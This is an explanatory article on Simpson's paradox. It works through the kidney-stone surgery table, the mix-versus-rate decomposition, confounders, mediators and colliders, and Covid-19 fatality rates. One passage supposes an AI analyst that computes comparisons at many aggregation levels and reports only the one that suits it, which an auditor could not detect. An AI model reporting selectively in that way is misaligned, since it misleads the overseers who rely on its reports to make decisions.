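# Simpson's Paradox and the Choice of Aggregation Level in Reported Statistics

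## Two true figures that point opposite ways

Simpson's paradox occurs when a comparison between two groups comes out one way in the combined data and the opposite way in every subgroup. This can happen even when every count and percentage is correct. The paradox matters to anyone who writes or reads reports of rates, because the writer has to decide whether to divide the data before comparing the groups, and when the paradox occurs, that decision determines which group looks better.

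### The kidney-stone comparison

A common example comes from the treatment of kidney stones. Small stones usually pass in the urine without treatment, but larger ones can block the flow of urine or lead to infection, and doctors may then have to break them up or remove them, according to NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) compared the effectiveness and cost of these treatments in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy, and extracorporeal shockwave lithotripsy*. They had results for 1,052 patients treated by a group of London hospitals between 1972 and 1985, according to Bottou's online essay about the study, *Confounding* (2018). Of these, 350 had open surgery, 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, 328 had lithotripsy (shock waves that break the stone into pieces small enough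 to pass) and 24 had both nephrolithotomy and lithotripsy. Charig and colleagues counted a treatment as a success if, after three months, the stones had gone or had shrunk to less than 2 mm.

The paradox appears when the first two groups are compared. In open surgery, a major operation, the surgeon cuts through to the kidney and removes or breaks the stone. *Managing Stones in the Kidney & Ureter*, a history from the British Association of Urological Surgeons, describes how Wickham, one of the 1986 study's four authors, cut into the kidney tissue itself. He clamped the kidney's artery and cooled the kidney with ice, which gave him up to an hour to work. Patients with badly lodged stones sometimes lost part or all of the kidney. In percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a form of keyhole surgery, the surgeon makes a small incision in the skin, passes a telescopic instrument through it into the kidney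 and draws the stone out.

These are the results for the two operations, first by the size of the stone and then for all patients together.

| | Open surgery | Percutaneous nephrolithotomy | Higher success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stones under 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) | Open surgery |
| Larger stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | Open surgery |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) | Percutaneous nephrolithotomy |

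The keyhole operation has the higher success rate in the bottom row, by about five percentage points, but open surgery has the higher rate in both rows above it, by about six points for small stones and four for large ones. Which operation a reader concludes worked better therefore depends on which rows they read.

Both sets of figures are correct. The bottom row matches the abstract that Charig and colleagues published, and the counts by stone size, which Bottou prints in full, add up to that row. The successes are 81 + 192 = 273 in one column and 234 + 55 = 289 in the other, and each column totals 350 patients. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (2019), a reanalysis of the same table, gives overall success rates of 0.88 for small stones and 0.72 for large ones, which match the counts (315 of 357 and 247 of 343).

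However, the gaps are modest for groups of this size. None of the three reaches the usual 5% threshold on a standard two-sided test for a difference between two proportions, so these counts alone do not establish that either operation was better. This makes the table weaker evidence about surgery, but it is still a valid example of the paradox. With ten times as many patients in every cell, the percentages would be identical, all three gaps would pass the test, and the rows would still contradict each other. The answer also has little bearing on current surgical practice. In a review of the history of stone surgery, Westenberg, Harper and colleagues report that by 2000 only 1% of the stone operations at the Institute of Urology, a major referral centre, were open.

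### Terms

The bottom row of the table gives *pooled figures*, which are rates or comparisons calculated from all the cases together. Each row above it describes a *stratum* (plural *strata*), one of the subgroups into which an analyst has divided the cases. The rates in those rows are *stratified figures*.

The *mix* of a group is the share of its cases in each stratum. Large stones made up 75% of the open surgery cases (263 of 350) but only 23% of the keyhole cases (80 of 350). *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, which uses the study as a worked example, explains that the mixes differed because doctors tended to give the newer, less aggressive operation to patients with smaller stones, which were easier to treat. The keyhole operation's 83% success rate therefore came mostly from easy cases, and this difference in mix is why the pooled row points the opposite way from the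 other two.

*Level of aggregation* means how finely an analyst divides the data before computing and comparing rates. The pooled row is the coarsest level, and dividing by stone size is one step finer. An analyst with the patients' records could divide further, for example by hospital or year of operation. At the finest level, each patient is a separate stratum, so no stratum contains both treatments to compare.

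A *reversal* occurs when the pooled comparison points one way and the comparison in every stratum points the other way. Write R(A) for the success rate of open surgery and R(B) for that of the keyhole operation. Then:

- over all patients, R(A) < R(B);
- among patients with small stones, R(A) > R(B);
- among patients with large stones, R(A) > R(B).

Simpson's paradox requires the overall comparison to reverse in every subgroup. If open surgery had done better on large stones and worse on small ones, the two operations would simply have suited different patients. Statisticians call that an interaction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) warns against confusing it with a reversal.

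Medical writers often include a cause in the definition of Simpson's paradox, though usage varies. Julious and Mullee (1994) discussed the kidney-stone study in a short *British Medical Journal* article, *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*. They presented the paradox as an extreme case of confounding, in which a "third factor reverses the effect first observed" (quoted in a letter of reply by Charig, 1995). Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, likewise trace the paradox to a confounder that the researcher overlooked. A *confounder* is a factor that influences both which group a case falls in and how the case turns out. Stone size fits this definition because it influenced both the doctors' choice of operation and the chance of success.

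The Stanford Encyclopedia defines the paradox in terms of associations between variables, whatever their cause. This usage is safer because a third factor that is not a confounder could produce exactly the same counts, and a definition that assumes confounding also assumes that the stratified figures are the ones to trust. "Reversal" and "Simpson's paradox in the strict sense" therefore refer here only to the arithmetical pattern.

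### How the paradox got its name

Statisticians knew of the effect for decades before it had a name. Karl Pearson described it in 1899, in a study of inherited fertility in people and racehorses. In 1903 Udny Yule showed that two things with no association inside any subgroup can appear associated once someone merges the subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Yule's case with people who sleep in their clothes and wake with a headache, an association that vanishes among people who drank the same amount the night before. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel set a reversal as an exercise in their 1934 logic textbook. Edward Simpson, a British statistician, published "The interpretation of interaction in contingency tables" in 1951. Contingency tables are cross-tabulations of counts, like the one above. In his medical example, the treatment does better among men (8 of 13 treated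 patients recover, against 4 of 7 untreated) and among women (12 of 27 against 2 of 5). The pooled result is a tie rather than a strict reversal, since half of each group recovers (20 of 40 treated and 6 of 12 untreated). Colin Blyth, who put "Simpson's paradox" in the title of a 1972 article, usually gets the credit for the name.

### What a recount cannot catch

Suppose a hospital manager in 1986 asked two analysts to report on the two operations. One wrote that percutaneous nephrolithotomy succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%. The other wrote that open surgery had the higher success rate for small stones and for large stones. Both reports are true, but a manager who read only the first would probably act differently from one who read only the second. An auditor who recounted the successes in all 700 sets of case notes and redid every division would find no error in either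 report.

Like the first manager, readers of the 1986 abstract saw only the pooled figures for each treatment, with no breakdown by stone size. A doctor who read no further would have concluded that the keyhole operation was more successful than open surgery. Nothing suggests that Charig and colleagues meant to mislead anyone. An abstract has little room, and they recommended a different treatment, lithotripsy, which had succeeded in 301 of 328 patients (92%) at an estimated £1,789 each, against £1,861 for the keyhole operation and £3,500 for open surgery. But that 92% is also a pooled figure, and the abstract does not give the mix of stones behind it.

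An analyst can thus produce the same one-sided report by accident or on purpose. Unlike most ways of misreporting data, such as giving a false count, choosing a level that favors one side leaves no discrepancy between the report and the records for an auditor to find. The auditor would have to think of a division that the report omits, obtain the data for it and rerun the comparison, which would be impossible if the analyst never passed on the sizes of the stones.

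When data show Simpson's paradox, both sides of a dispute can cite a true figure. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the share of confirmed cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China, but within every age group it was higher in China. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives this example, drawn from work by von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf. An official could accurately cite the overall rate to defend China's record, or the rates by age group to defend Italy's.

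The finer figures are not always the right ones, so an auditor cannot simply insist on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the same data can come from a situation in which one should divide them and from another in which one should not, and that no statistic computed from the data can distinguish the two. Even in the kidney-stone case, where most commentators prefer the figures by stone size, the matter stays slightly open. Bottou raises the possibility that the availability of an experienced surgeon affected both the choice of operation and its result. He says there is no way to know whether dividing the figures further by surgeon would reverse the comparison again, because the table has no column for surgeon.

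The difficulty is greatest when one party analyses the data and another, the *overseer*, relies on the analyst's report to make a decision. The overseer may be a person or a body, such as the hospital manager, a court or a regulator. Overseers ask for reports because they lack the time or skill to work through the records themselves, so they also seldom know how else the data could have been divided. The analyst may be a person or an *AI analyst*, an AI system that receives data and a question and decides itself how to analyse the data and report the results. Such a system can easily compute the comparison at a great many levels and then report only one.

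An analyst can choose the conclusion by choosing the aggregation level only when the data contain a reversal, and checking the arithmetic will not expose that choice. If open surgery leads in the pooled figures and in every stratum of every defensible division, changing the level may widen or narrow the gap but cannot put keyhole surgery ahead. The analyst's influence over the conclusion therefore depends on when reversals can occur, which depends on the mix of cases.

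## How differences in group mix reverse a comparison

A pooled rate is an average of the stratum rates in which each stratum counts in proportion to its number of cases. Two groups with different mixes therefore average their stratum rates with different weights, and that can be enough to reverse a comparison. In the kidney-stone study, small stones made up 25% of the open surgery cases (87 of 350) but 77% of the keyhole cases (270 of 350). Multiplying each success rate by its share of the cases, and adding the results, gives back the pooled figures:

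- open surgery: (0.249 × 93.1%) + (0.751 × 73.0%) = 78.0%
- percutaneous nephrolithotomy: (0.771 × 86.7%) + (0.229 × 68.8%) = 82.6%

This rule is the law of total probability. Blyth used it in his 1972 article to explain the paradox, according to *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014). Each operation's pooled rate is close to its rate for the stone size that made up most of its cases.

### Splitting the gap into a rate part and a mix part

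The pooled gap, surgery minus keyhole, is −4.57 percentage points. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a gap into one part that comes from the stratum rates and another that comes from the mix. For each stratum, let w be its share of a group's cases and r the success rate in it, with A for surgery and B for the keyhole operation. Then R(A) − R(B) is the sum of two parts:

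- rate part: for each stratum, (rA − rB) × the average of wA and wB, added up over the strata;
- mix part: for each stratum, (wA − wB) × the average of rA and rB, added up over the strata.

The split is exact, because the cross terms cancel when one multiplies out the brackets. For the kidney stones it works out as follows.

| | Small stones | Large stones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of cases | 51.0% | 49.0% | |
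| Difference in success rate (points) | +6.44 | +4.25 | |
| **Rate part** (product of the two rows above) | +3.28 | +2.08 | **+5.37** |
| Difference in share of cases (points) | −52.3 | +52.3 | |
| Average success rate | 89.9% | 70.9% | |
| **Mix part** (product of the two rows above) | −47.00 | +37.06 | **−9.94** |

The two parts add up to −4.57 points. Surgery gains 5.4 points from better results within each stone size and loses 9.9 because it was used for many more of the difficult cases.

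The rate part is the gap between the two *standardised rates*, which are the rates the groups would have if each kept its own stratum rates but both had the same stated mix of strata. With 51% small stones in both groups, surgery would have succeeded in 83.3% of cases and the keyhole operation in 77.9%. These are almost the pooled figures with the two treatments swapped.

Averaging the two mixes is a convention, and other weights give slightly different splits. With surgery's mix, the rate part is +4.8 and the mix part is −9.4; with the keyhole mix, they are +5.9 and −10.5. The rate part is positive whichever mix is used, because surgery has the higher success rate in both strata and any average of two positive gaps is positive. A reversal therefore always means that the mix part has the opposite sign to the rate part and is larger in size. The split is arithmetic and doesn't identify causes,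 since the results would be the same if the operations had affected stone size.

### When a reversal can occur

With two strata, the mix part is the difference in the share of small stones (−52.3 points) times the difference between the average success rates for small and large stones (19.0 points). If either difference is zero, the mix part is zero and the pooled comparison must agree with the strata. A reversal therefore requires the factor that divides the data to be related to both the group and the outcome. A theorem from Lindley and Novick (1981) and Mittal (1991), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, implies that the group ahead in the pooled figures must also have the larger share of the stratum with better outcomes. Here, the keyhole operation had the larger share of small stones, which were easier to treat.

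Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox: A Singularity of Statistical and Inductive Inference*, prove a slightly stricter requirement for a reversal with two strata, which is that the outcome must differ between the strata within each group. If surgery had succeeded equally often with small and large stones, its pooled success rate would have been the same whatever its mix of cases. The keyhole operation had a lower success rate for both sizes, so its pooled rate would also have been lower.

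A reversal requires the grouping variable to be related to both treatment and outcome, but these relations may be too weak to produce one. If 37% of the stones treated by surgery and 65% of those treated by the keyhole operation had been small, with the success rates for each size unchanged, both pooled rates would have been 80.4%. If the two percentages had been closer together around the same average, surgery would have stayed ahead overall. When the mixes are equal, a reversal is impossible because the pooled gap is a weighted average of the gaps within each stratum. For these two operations, it would lie between 4.3 and 6.4 points in surgery's favour.

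The stratum rates can also rule out a reversal, whatever the mix. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest figures, so surgery's pooled rate must be between 73% and 93%, and the keyhole operation's between 69% and 87%. Because these ranges overlap, the keyhole operation could have the higher pooled rate. If surgery had succeeded with 88% of large stones, its lowest rate would have exceeded the keyhole operation's highest, and no allocation of patients could have reversed the comparison. *Viewing Simpson's Paradox* (2018) applies this condition to university admissions. If the lowest departmental admission rate for women exceeded the highest for men, women would have the higher overall rate even if they mostly applied to the most competitive departments.

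Conversely, Mittal showed that whenever the ranges overlap, some choice of stratum sizes produces a reversal without changing the stratum rates. A reader who has only the stratum rates can therefore sometimes rule out a reversal, but otherwise needs the mix to know whether one has happened.

A similar condition applies to continuous measurements. *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (Spanos, 2016) gives an example in which a predictor and an outcome have a correlation of 0.5, and a third variable has a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome and 0.8 with the predictor. The product of the last two correlations, 0.56, exceeds 0.5, so adding the third variable to the regression reverses the sign of the predictor's slope, from +0.5 to −0.167. This product corresponds to the mix part in a table of rates.

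A comparison of the same activity at two dates can also reverse if the mix changes between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from baseball. Batters have become better at hitting difficult pitches and no worse at hitting easy ones, yet they appear to strike out more than they used to because pitchers now throw a larger share of difficult pitches.

### What random assignment does to the mix

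In a randomised trial, chance determines each patient's treatment, so neither the size of the stone nor the doctor's opinion of it can influence the choice. In a large trial, the two groups therefore have nearly the same mix of stone sizes. Suppose half of all patients had small stones and a trial split 700 patients at random into two groups of 350. The shares of small stones in the two groups would typically differ by about 4 points, the standard error of the difference. With the kidney-stone rates, the shares would have to differ by about 28 points just to produce a tie, so a reversal by stone size would be practically impossible. With only ten patients in each group, the share of small stones would be at least 30 points higher in the keyhole group than in the surgery group about 13% of the time.

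Random assignment tends to give the treatment groups a similar mix of every characteristic the patients had beforehand, including those that nobody recorded. It does not protect against differences that arise after assignment. If an investigator divides a trial's patients by a complication that one of the treatments makes more common, the mixes will differ however large the trial is, and the results within the subgroups can contradict the pooled result. The computer scientist Judea Pearl accounts for this in what he calls the causal sure-thing principle, under which an action that raises the probability of an outcome in every subgroup must raise it overall, provided that the action does not change how the population divides into the subgroups.

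Pooling patients from several randomised trials can also bring the problem back. One trial may give the new treatment to two thirds of its patients and another to one third. The treatment groups are comparable within each trial, but after pooling, most patients on the new treatment come from the first trial and most on the old treatment come from the second. If patients in one trial were sicker, the combined comparison can reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that researchers who combine trials properly therefore compute an effect within each trial and average the effects, instead of adding up the patients.

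### Weaker forms of the same effect

Yule described a form that falls short of a full reversal, in which an association appears only when groups are pooled. Invented numbers can illustrate this using the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of people who sleep in their clothes. Among heavy drinkers, 32 of 40 who slept in their clothes woke with a headache, as did 8 of 10 who undressed, which is 80% either way. Among sober people, the figures were 1 of 10 and 4 of 40, or 10% either way. Pooled, 66% of those who slept in their clothes had a headache, against 24% of those who undressed. The mix part accounts for this entire 42-point gap, because the headache rates within each drinking group are equal.

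Good and Mittal (1987), in *The Amalgamation and Geometry of Two-by-Two Contingency Tables*, identified a broader pattern they called the amalgamation paradox, in which the pooled association lies above or below the range of the stratum associations. Full reversals and Yule's form are both special cases, but the pattern can also occur without a change of direction. Suppose the two operations had swapped patient mixes, so that 77% of open surgery patients and 25% of keyhole patients had small stones, while the success rates for each stone size stayed the same. Surgery would then lead by 15.3 points in the pooled figures, although its lead was only 6.4 points for small stones and 4.3 for large ones. An analyst who wanted surgery to look good could report the pooled difference, which would more than double surgery's advantage without changing which operation came out ahead.

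Equal mixes prevent this exaggeration when one measures the association as the difference or ratio of two rates, but not when one uses some other common measures.

### The odds ratio in a balanced trial

Epidemiologists often report an odds ratio, which is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in the other. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 90% chance means odds of 9 and a 50% chance means odds of 1. A hypothetical trial has 100 treated and 100 untreated patients with mild cases, and the same numbers with severe cases.

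| | Recovered, treated | Recovered, untreated | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 9.0 |
| Severe cases | 50% | 10% | 40 points | 9.0 |
| All cases | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 5.4 |

The mixes are identical and the difference in recovery is 40 points on every row, yet the odds ratio falls from 9 to 5.4 when the two kinds of case are pooled. This happens because pooling averages the percentages, and odds do not rise linearly with percentages. Treated patients had odds of 9 and 1 in the two strata. Their pooled recovery rate of 70% gives odds of 2.33, which is well below the arithmetic mean of 5 and also below the geometric mean of 3, the more suitable average for ratios. Untreated patients had odds of 1 and 0.11, with a geometric mean of 0.33, and their pooled odds are 0.43. Pooling therefore moves both groups closer to even odds, and the ratio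 between them is 2.33/0.43 = 5.4 instead of 3/0.33 = 9.

Statisticians call a measure that behaves like this *non-collapsible*. *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* (Dong, Cai and Zhao, 2024) reproduces an example from the epidemiologist Sander Greenland in which the pooled value is lower than the value for either group. Each arm of a study contains 50 men and 100 women. Of the treated patients, 45 men and 30 women die; of the untreated, 30 men and 10 women die. The odds ratio for death is 6.0 among men, 3.9 among women and 2.75 overall. The difference in death rates is 30 percentage points for men and 20 for women, and the overall difference of 23.3 points lies between them, as expected.

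The anomaly affects only the size of the association. An odds ratio is above 1 exactly when the first group has the higher rate, so if balanced mixes keep the rates from reversing, they also keep the odds ratio from crossing 1. But a change in the odds ratio when the data are divided does not prove that the mixes differed or that the pooled comparison was biased. Dong and colleagues advise against using odds ratios without a good reason, and recommend that researchers who do use them report the subgroup figures when the effect varies between subgroups.

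### Reversals that come from chance

A table based on a small sample can show a reversal that is absent from the underlying probabilities, which are the rates the results would approach as more patients were treated in the same way. Chance may give the two groups different mixes, or it may shift the rates within strata in a direction that more cases would not confirm.

In the kidney-stone table, the difference in mix is 52 points, about 16 times its standard error, so doctors were almost certainly allocating patients by stone size or something close to it. Surgery's lead among stones of the same size is much less certain, at 5.4 points with a standard error of about 3.4. If the two operations were equally good for stones of the same size, the table would be an instance of Yule's form, and surgery's lead in both strata would be due to chance.

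Allen Downey searched survey data for examples of the paradox and found 19, but wrote on his blog that many of them "turn out to be statistical noise". One of the 19 related people's answers about premarital sex to their confidence in the press, with respondents grouped by political alignment.

Chance imbalances in the mix become rare as samples grow. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with an example that the philosopher Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and co-authors devised to show that a reversal need not involve causes. Two bags hold 1,200 marbles in total. In the first bag, 90% of the big marbles and 80% of the small ones are red. In the second, the shares are 33% and 10%. But in the two bags together, 56% of the big marbles and 70% of the small ones are red. The comparison reverses because big marbles make up a quarter of the first bag and three quarters of the second. Dong and colleagues calculate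 that such a large difference in mix would arise less than once in a million times if size had no bearing on which bag a marble went into. They conclude that reversals caused by chance imbalances matter little in scientific practice.

A reversal can occur without a confounder when a chance imbalance between groups persists. In a hypothetical case adapted from the philosopher Elliott Sober, selfish animals have more offspring on average than altruistic ones in each of two groups (4 against 3, and 2 against 1), but fewer across both groups combined (2.4 against 2.6), because most of the altruists live in the more fertile group. That imbalance could have begun by luck, when a few founders split off from a larger population. The pooled figures would still mislead anyone who wanted to know how selfishness affects the number of offspring.

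Adding data can also change whether a reversal appears. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay prove that as cases are added to a table, and none removed, a reversal can appear, disappear, appear in the opposite direction, disappear again, and so on forever. Their proof uses a sequence of cases constructed to produce this pattern. If cases keep coming from the same source with fixed probabilities, the rates and group mixes stabilize, and the reversal usually either persists or disappears for good. In an epidemic these probabilities change, and Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay note that the reversal in the early Covid-19 death rates for Italy and China might not have persisted in later data.

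Spanos makes a different objection, that many famous reversals are untrustworthy because the statistical model behind the pooled figure is wrong. A larger sample would not fix this. In his example of schooling and income among 100 working people in their thirties, a single line fitted to all of them slopes downwards, as if each extra year of school lowered income by about $470. Separate lines for the 50 men and the 50 women both slope upwards. Fitting a single line assumes that incomes scatter evenly around it, but the men's lie mostly above the line and the women's mostly below. Spanos therefore rejects the downward slope and concludes that there was never a sound result to reverse. He treats pooled admission rates in the same way when the rates vary between departments.

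The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing a 2021 version of the argument, replies that this standard seems to rule out any population in which effects really differ between subgroups. The kidney-stone figures suggest another problem with the standard. Success rates varied with stone size, so by Spanos's test the pooled 83% for the keyhole operation would be untrustworthy. Yet it is a reasonable estimate of how often the operation succeeds among patients with the mix of stones those hospitals treated with it, and it misleads only when someone applies it to patients with a different mix.

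## Which level answers which question

Whether an analyst should divide the data depends on the question and on how the dividing factor came to be related to the treatment and the outcome. The analyst can't determine either from the counts alone, so the right choice can differ even when the table is the same.

### One table, three causal stories

On the usual reading of the 1986 study, stone size is a confounder. In a causal diagram, where arrows run from each factor to what it influences, stone size has arrows to both the operation and success, and the operation has an arrow to success. Isolating the operation's effect requires comparing patients with stones of the same size, so the stratified figures are the right ones for that purpose, and they favour open surgery.

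Now suppose the same counts came from a trial that randomly assigned 700 patients to drug A or drug B and recorded their blood pressure a week later. In the table, drug A replaces open surgery, drug B replaces the keyhole operation, normal blood pressure replaces small stones, and high blood pressure replaces large ones. Blood pressure is normal in 77% of the patients on drug B and 25% of those on drug A, and patients with normal blood pressure recover more often. Blood pressure is a *mediator*, a factor through which a treatment produces part of its effect on the outcome. The arrows run from the drug to blood pressure, from blood pressure to recovery, and directly from the drug to recovery.

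Drug A still has the higher recovery rate in both rows, but drug B is the better choice because lowering blood pressure is part of how it works. Comparing only patients whose blood pressure ended up the same leaves out that benefit. A doctor can choose the drug but not the resulting blood pressure, so the doctor needs the *total effect*, which is the difference the drug makes by all routes. The pooled figures show this effect, with 83% of patients recovering on drug B and 78% on drug A.

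In a third story, the rows record whether patients returned a questionnaire after the trial ended. Recovered patients were more willing to reply, and the clinics that gave drug B sent out reminders. With the same counts, 81% of recovered patients on drug B replied, as did 59% of those who did not recover. On drug A, the shares were 30% and 8%. The reply is a *collider*, a factor influenced by two others, with arrows into it from both the drug and recovery.

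Drug A has the higher recovery rate both among patients who returned the form and among those who did not, but returning a form cannot have cured anyone. Patients on drug A got no reminders, and hardly any of them replied unless they had recovered, which raises drug A's recovery rate among those who replied. Patients on drug B did get reminders, and those who ignored them were disproportionately people who had done badly, which lowers drug B's rate among those who did not reply. Dividing the data created drug A's lead, so the pooled figures are again the right ones to use.

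Something similar happened with the SAT, an American college admission test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces figures in which the average verbal score rose from 501 in 1992 to 516 in 2002, while the average within every band of school grades, from A+ to C, fell by 7 to 12 points. The likely reason is grade inflation. As schools marked more generously, the best students in each band moved up to the next, where they were weaker than the students already there. Comparing students with the same grade therefore means comparing stronger students in 1992 with weaker ones in 2002, so the falls within bands are not evidence that students got worse.

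### Why the counts cannot identify the story

Two processes can generate the kidney-stone table. In the confounder process, 51% of patients arrive with small stones. Doctors then give open surgery (treatment A) to 24.4% of the patients with small stones and 76.7% of those with large ones, and each treatment succeeds at the table's rate for that stone size. In the mediator process, half the patients get treatment A and half get B. The second factor then takes its favourable value in 24.9% of the A cases and 77.1% of the B cases, and the same four success rates apply.

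Among 700 patients, the confounder process produces 700 × 0.51 × 0.244 ≈ 87 A cases in the favourable row, and the mediator process produces 700 × 0.50 × 0.249 ≈ 87. The other cells also match, so the table can't show which process produced it. Ten times as many patients would only make the estimates of the same percentages more precise. A mediator process could also produce any other table that a confounder process could.

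You need knowledge from outside the table to tell whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. The order of events is often enough, since a kidney stone's size precedes the operation and the trial measured blood pressure after patients took the drug. But a column headed "blood pressure" with no date of measurement could hold either.

Even when software chooses the subgroups, someone must first judge the causal role of each variable. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) describes an algorithm for people without training in causal inference. It splits a dataset repeatedly, first to make the treated and untreated people in each subgroup similar in background, and then to find subgroups in which the treatment has opposite effects. In one example, participants in a job training programme earned less than non-participants overall but more among both Black and non-Black people. Black people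 had lower incomes on average and joined the programme more often. The method assumes that every variable it may split on is a confounder or changes the size of the effect, and that none is a collider.

### The back-door criterion

In 1993, Pearl published the back-door criterion, a general test for which factors to divide the data by. It concerns the *paths* in a causal diagram, which are chains of arrows linking the treatment to the outcome, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path begins with an arrow pointing into the treatment, and it can make the treatment and the outcome correlated even if the treatment has no effect. In the kidney-stone diagram, stone size creates a back-door path because it has arrows to both the operation and success.

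Dividing the data by a common cause or an intermediate link on a path blocks that path. A path through a collider carries no association at first, but dividing by the collider opens it. A set of factors meets the back-door criterion if none of them is an effect of the treatment and together they block every back-door path.

An analyst who has such a set can work out the total effect from ordinary records. For each treatment, the analyst multiplies the success rate in each stratum by that stratum's share of *all* patients, and adds up the results:

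P(success | do(treatment)) = sum over strata of P(success | treatment, stratum) × P(stratum)

The "do" distinguishes giving everyone a treatment from observing the people who happened to receive it. The result is a rate standardised to the mix of the whole population.

The back-door criterion does not require an analyst to divide the data by everything that affects the outcome. If older patients recovered less often but age was unrelated to the choice of operation, age would lie on no back-door path, and the analyst could leave it out. An earlier account, published by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright in 1979, required a comparison to hold all other causes of the outcome fixed.

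Dividing patients by a variable recorded before the treatment can also be misleading. Suppose patients were more likely to have seen a specialist in the past if they were rich or had a certain inherited disease. Suppose also that wealth influenced which operation they got, and the disease influenced recovery. The past visit is then a collider, even though it came before the operation. Among patients who had seen a specialist, those who were not rich would have the disease more often, so dividing by the visit would link wealth to the disease and, through them, the operation to recovery.

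### The adjusted kidney-stone result

If stone size is the only common cause of the operation and its success, dividing the patients by it meets the criterion. The standardised rates for the combined mix, 83.3% for open surgery and 77.9% for the keyhole operation, are then the adjusted success rates. *Causal Confirmation Measures* weights the same data by the overall mix and also favours open surgery. The 5.4-point gap estimates how much more often treatment would have succeeded if all 700 patients had had open surgery than if all had had the keyhole operation. The estimate is still subject to chance, because adjustment does not enlarge the sample.

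Using a different mix changes which patients the estimate describes. The 350 patients who had the keyhole operation would have had a success rate of 88.5% with open surgery instead of 82.6%, or about 21 more successes. The success rate for the patients who had open surgery would have fallen from 78.0% to 73.2% with the keyhole operation.

These estimates may still be wrong, because Charig and colleagues compared open operations from 1972–80 with keyhole operations from 1980–85. Few patients can have had a real choice between the two, which complicates the usual explanation that doctors chose the operation to suit the stone. The mix of stone sizes may instead have changed because doctors began to operate on smaller stones once a less drastic operation was available.

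Dividing by stone size would correct for that change in the mix, but not for anything else that changed over time and affected success. If general care was better in the 1980s, it would have improved the keyhole operation's figures, and open surgery's true lead would be larger than 5.4 points. Better imaging could have had the opposite effect by revealing leftover fragments that doctors in the 1970s would have missed.

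An analyst cannot fix this by also dividing the data by year, because nearly every year would contain only one of the operations. This violates overlap, or positivity, the requirement that every kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving either treatment. Teng and Lin list it among the standard assumptions of causal inference.

Charig replied to Julious and Mullee in a 1995 letter in the *British Medical Journal* headed "Multiple regression would confound the clinicians". Multiple regression, a common way to adjust for several factors at once, also needs overlap. Without it, regression can only extrapolate from one period to the other.

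### Covid-19 deaths in Italy and China

The comparison of early Covid-19 deaths in Italy and China involves a mediator. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compares Italian figures from 9 March 2020 with a Chinese study from 17 February. A case fatality rate is the share of confirmed cases that end in death. The shares of cases below are calculated from the paper's counts.

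| Age | Fatality rate, Italy | Fatality rate, China | Share of cases, Italy | Share of cases, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 10–19 | 0% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 20–29 | 0% | 0.2% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 30–39 | 0% | 0.2% | 5.9% | 17.0% |
| 40–49 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 11.1% | 19.2% |
| 50–59 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 18.1% | 22.4% |
| 60–69 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 18.3% | 19.2% |
| 70–79 | 6.4% | 8.0% | 22.2% | 8.8% |
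| 80 and over | 13.2% | 14.8% | 19.1% | 3.2% |
| **All ages** | **4.4%** (357 of 8,026) | **2.3%** (1,023 of 44,672) | | |

China has the higher fatality rate in every age group from ten upwards, which reverses the overall comparison. Nobody under ten had died in either country. People aged 60 or over made up 60% of Italy's confirmed cases and 31% of China's.

In the causal diagram that von Kügelgen and colleagues assume, the country influences the age of the people who become confirmed cases, and age influences whether they die. Age is not a confounder in this diagram, because a patient's age does not determine which country reports the case. Another arrow, directly from country to death, represents everything else that differs between the countries, including hospital beds, ventilators, air pollution and public policy. They call these other differences a country's "approach".

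The total effect of changing country from China to Italy is then the difference between the pooled rates, an increase of 2.2 percentage points. To find out how much of it comes from age, von Kügelgen and colleagues calculate what would happen if only the age mix or only the rates within age groups changed. Their counts give four combinations of age mix and rates.

| | With China's age mix | With Italy's age mix |
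|---|---|---|
| China's rates by age | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| Italy's rates by age | 1.5% | 4.4% |

Moving down the first column gives the *natural direct effect*, −0.8 points, which is the change if China had kept its age mix but had Italy's rates at each age. Moving across the top row gives the *natural indirect effect*, +3.3 points, which is the change if China had kept its own rates but had Italy's age mix. The direct effect favours Italy and the indirect effect favours China.

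The two add up to 2.5 points instead of 2.2 because Italy's lower rates made more difference among older patients. They lower the overall rate by 0.8 points with China's age mix but by 1.1 with Italy's. Kitagawa's method of averaging the two mixes would give −0.9 and +3.1, which add up to the total, but those averages don't describe what would happen to either country's patients.

Which effect matters depends on the question. An official who wants to know whether a 65-year-old with the disease was more likely to survive in Italy or China needs the rates for that age, while comparing the two countries' care in general requires a direct effect. The total effect is more useful for explaining why one country had more deaths per thousand confirmed cases. Disputes over discrimination also often depend on direct effects, as when choice of department mediates the effect of an applicant's sex on university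 admission.

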